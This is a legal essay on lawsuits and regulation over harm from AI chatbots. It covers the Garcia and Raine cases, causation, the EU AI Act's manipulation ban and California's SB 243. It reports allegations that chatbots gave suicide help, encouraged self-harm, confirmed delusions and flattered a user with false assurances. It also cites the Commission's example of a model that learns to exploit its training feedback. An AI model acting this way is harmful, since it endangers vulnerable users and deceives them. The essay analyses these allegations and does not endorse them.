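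A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. The plaintiff has to show that the manufacturer knew or could have known of the danger, that it didn't warn users adequately, and that a warning would have made a difference. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes doesn't cover the risk that it may reinforce a delusion. But OpenAI could answer that a line of small print is unlikely to stop someone who already believes he has been chosen to save the world.

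All of these claims depend on whether a chatbot is a product. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Strict product liability generally doesn't cover services. In 2023 a Los Angeles judge accepted a similar argument about social media platforms but let the users sue for negligence. If judges treat chatbots the same way, families can still sue but will have to prove that the company was careless.

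### The Garcia case

The only detailed American ruling on these questions came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in a Florida federal court in October 2024, alleging that the companion app Character.AI had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. Her claims against the app's maker, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet, included product liability, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), the defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim and that the app was not a product. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

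On May 20, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She dismissed Alphabet from the case and the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. She held that the app was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas expressed in it. Her examples of such defects were the alleged lack of age checks and of tools for reporting problems. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

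Conway also let the claims against Google continue. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) explains that Garcia alleged Google had contributed technology essential to the app, so Google could be liable as a component maker.

Conway had to assume in this ruling that Garcia's allegations were true, and decided only that they would justify a lawsuit if Garcia could prove them. The ruling was not a finding against the company, though newspapers have sometimes treated it as one. Garcia never had to prove her allegations, because the parties agreed to a settlement in principle in January 2026 and the plaintiffs dismissed the case for good on October 15. The court record doesn't include the terms. Other families settled with the same defendants.

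Character Technologies had filed for bankruptcy three days before the dismissal. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, notes that the company had struggled to earn revenue and faced lawsuits over minors' deaths, so the lawsuits may not have been the only cause. The bankruptcy affects anyone with a claim who hasn't yet settled. Kentucky's attorney general has also sued the company, alleging that its chatbots encouraged users to starve and injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, reports that the company has since added safety measures and that he couldn't reproduce the alleged behavior.

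### Raine and the cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son practical help with suicide and offered to draft a note. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and has argued that he broke its terms of use. In a statement quoted by ThePrint, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

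In February 2026 a California judge coordinated the Raine suit with 11 others, including Brooks's. Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the group. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reports that at a July hearing, lawyers for the families predicted the group would reach at least 50 cases. By December it had 33. Microsoft is also a defendant.

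| Case | Main allegation | Defendant's answer | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | Character.AI caused a boy's death | The app is not a product, and its speech is protected | Settled and dismissed |
| *Raine* | ChatGPT helped a boy to kill himself | ChatGPT didn't cause the death and urged him to get help | Pending with the coordinated cases |
| Soelberg estate | ChatGPT confirmed a man's belief that his mother was spying on him, before he killed her and himself | Asked the court to dismiss or pause the suit | Pending in federal court |
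| Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT helped a gunman plan his attack | It couldn't have known his plans and had no duty to warn | Motion to dismiss argued in autumn 2026 |

In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to halt the federal Soelberg case. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he refused because a parallel suit in state court wouldn't resolve every claim. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

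Moen, whose firm makes an app, found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by October 25, 2026, but the search covered only federal dockets and attorneys general's websites. There was also no reported ruling on whether experts may testify that a chatbot caused a delusion or a suicide. The settlements in *Garcia* and the related cases postponed that question, and the San Francisco judge will probably be the first to face it.

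### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

An American plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose heavy chatbot use multiplies the risk of psychosis by R. The share of heavy users' cases that would not have happened otherwise is then:

1 − 1/R

If heavy use raises the risk by 10 per cent, R is 1.1 and the share is about 9 per cent. Chatbots could then be causing thousands of breakdowns a year, yet each user would probably lose in court, because his breakdown would most likely have happened anyway. If statistics were his only evidence, he would need to show that heavy use more than doubles the risk. A federal appeals court applied this arithmetic to a morning-sickness drug in 1995, after the Supreme Court sent *Daubert* back to it.

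Chat logs and medical records can strengthen a particular user's case. If a delusion grew step by step out of a conversation about pi, and doctors have ruled out mania, drugs and lack of sleep, the average risk matters less. The company can use the same records to suggest other causes, as OpenAI did with Raine. The two sides in the social media lawsuits have been arguing over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Such evidence may distress an already suffering family, but jurors can't judge causation fairly without knowing what else was happening.

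In suicide cases, proving causation can raise the question of whether the user could still choose, which product liability seemed to avoid. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a careless person is liable for someone else's suicide if he caused a mental condition that produced an uncontrollable impulse, but not if the person who died understood what he was doing and could have stopped himself. If a judge applies that rule to chatbots, experts will have to testify about whether a particular boy could still choose, which is very close to what Margaret Singer claimed to know about religious converts.

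Families can reasonably reply that when someone tells a chatbot he wants to die, suicide is foreseeable and is the danger a safeguard should address, so it shouldn't break the causal link between the company's conduct and the death. Hospitals can be liable for failing to protect suicidal patients even when those patients act deliberately. But a hospital has accepted the patient into its care, and courts haven't decided whether a chatbot company owes its users a similar duty.

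Product liability claims may also fail when a chatbot user suffered delusions but no physical injury. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a case against the gambling company DraftKings in which a federal judge dismissed claims about addiction because New York requires a physical injury for product liability. A claim by a user who lost his savings and his marriage to a delusion might be dismissed for the same reason.

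European law will soon be more favorable to injured users. A new product liability directive, which covers products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and medically recognized psychological harm as an injury. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology still makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, but the claimant shows that it is likely, the court must presume it unless the company disproves it.

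### The European ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act also bans some manipulative systems outright. Article 5(1)(a), in force since February 2025, applies when all of these conditions hold:

1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
3. These have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting a person's behavior, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
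4. As a result, the person makes a decision that he or she would not otherwise have made.
5. This causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator doesn't have to show that anyone intended to distort behavior. But the word "purposefully" in the second condition seems to require intent. In guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission said that a technique can count if it objectively aims at undermining a person's autonomy, and that a system may pick up such techniques without anyone intending it. One of its examples is a model that learns to exploit the human feedback it is trained on, which closely matches the experiments on feedback training. However, the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret "purposefully" more narrowly.

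For material distortion, the Commission drew on European consumer law, where a practice can be unfair even if the trader meant no harm. Impairment has to be appreciable, so slight pressure isn't enough. The Commission also said the ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion, such as open argument that respects a person's freedom to decide. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To judge whether it is significant, regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

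Suppose Brooks had lived in Brussels. A regulator could use his log to show that ChatGPT repeatedly assured him of something false, and that he made decisions because of it, such as warning government agencies about his discovery. The regulator could plausibly argue that this impaired his ability to make an informed decision. It would have more trouble showing that the praise was a manipulative technique rather than a mistake, so it would want OpenAI's training records. It would also have to argue that three weeks of delusion and the distress that followed amounted to significant harm.

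Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The regulator has to prove the case. Harmed users can complain, but Article 5 doesn't itself give them compensation.

### Companion-chatbot laws

Some American states have taken a simpler approach and listed things that companies must do. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes most customer-service bots. Operators have to:

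- tell users that the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person might think it was human;
- maintain and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users in danger to a crisis service;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit images from those minors.

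From July 2027 they must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, similarly requires regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human and a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts. The reminders go to adults as well as children, and the attorney general enforces the law.

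An early version of SB 243 would also have required companies to stop their chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the app more. Legislators removed that part, so the final law does little about the flattery and emotional pressure that worry researchers. The reminders are also unlikely to help someone who thinks the company has ordered a conscious chatbot to deny it is conscious. But the requirements are easy to check. An investigator can type a message about suicide and see whether the chatbot offers a crisis line, without diagnosing any user.

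### The burden of proof under each rule

| Rule | What has to be proved | Who has to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A deliberate falsehood that the user justifiably relied on, and a resulting loss | The user |
| Consumer protection | A misleading statement or practice | The state |
| Undue influence | A relationship of trust or power and a suspicious transfer | The user at first, then often the recipient |
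| Design defect (risk and benefit) | The design caused the injury, and its risks outweighed its benefits | The user proves causation; in California the company must justify the design |
| Failure to warn | A danger the company could have known about, and an injury that a warning would have prevented | The user |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A manipulative technique, a distorted decision, and actual or likely significant harm | The regulator |
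| SB 243 | A breach of a listed duty and a resulting injury | The user |

The shifting burden in design cases matters most where the company holds the evidence. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) compares the coordinated cases to the tobacco litigation, in which internal documents showed what manufacturers had known. Plaintiffs in California can demand such documents before trial, but settlements like the one in *Garcia* usually end that search before the public learns anything from it.

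### Free expression

Character Technologies made the strongest general objection to these suits when it argued that the First Amendment protects media and technology companies from liability for allegedly harmful speech. Its precedents included *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which a California appeal court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records, including one with the song "Suicide Solution". The court feared that musicians and writers would censor themselves if they had to pay damages for the reactions of their most troubled listeners. Justice Anderson expressed a similar worry about religion in his *Molko* dissent.

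Osbourne recorded the same words for everybody and knew nothing about the young man who died, whereas a chatbot writes its reply to one person, sometimes just after that person has said he wants to die. American courts have punished people for what they said to someone in that state. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who at 17 had urged her suicidal boyfriend by phone and text message to kill himself. The judges rejected her free-speech defence. They also relied on the idea that her pressure had overcome his will, which shows that courts haven't given up that idea altogether. But Carter knew what she was urging him to do, and nobody has shown that a chatbot or its maker had such knowledge.

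Conway distinguished defects in an app from the ideas in it, much as Mosk distinguished a recruiter's lie from the church's beliefs. This distinction works well for age checks and crisis referrals, since a company can add them without changing the opinions its chatbot expresses. It works less well for sycophancy, where the alleged defect is that the chatbot agreed with someone. If juries could award damages whenever a chatbot encouraged a belief that the user's relatives thought mad, companies would have good reason to stop their chatbots from discussing unpopular religions. Courts could reduce this danger by limiting such lawsuits to statements that someone can check, such as that a proof is correct.

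The suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who killed himself in April 2026, contains both kinds of claim. According to Focal News, his father alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and made dark statements drawn from the Stoics. He also alleges that when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. OpenAI has good grounds for resisting liability for Stoic ideas, which are available in any library. A jury could decide the claim about ChatGPT's response to his question without judging a philosophy.
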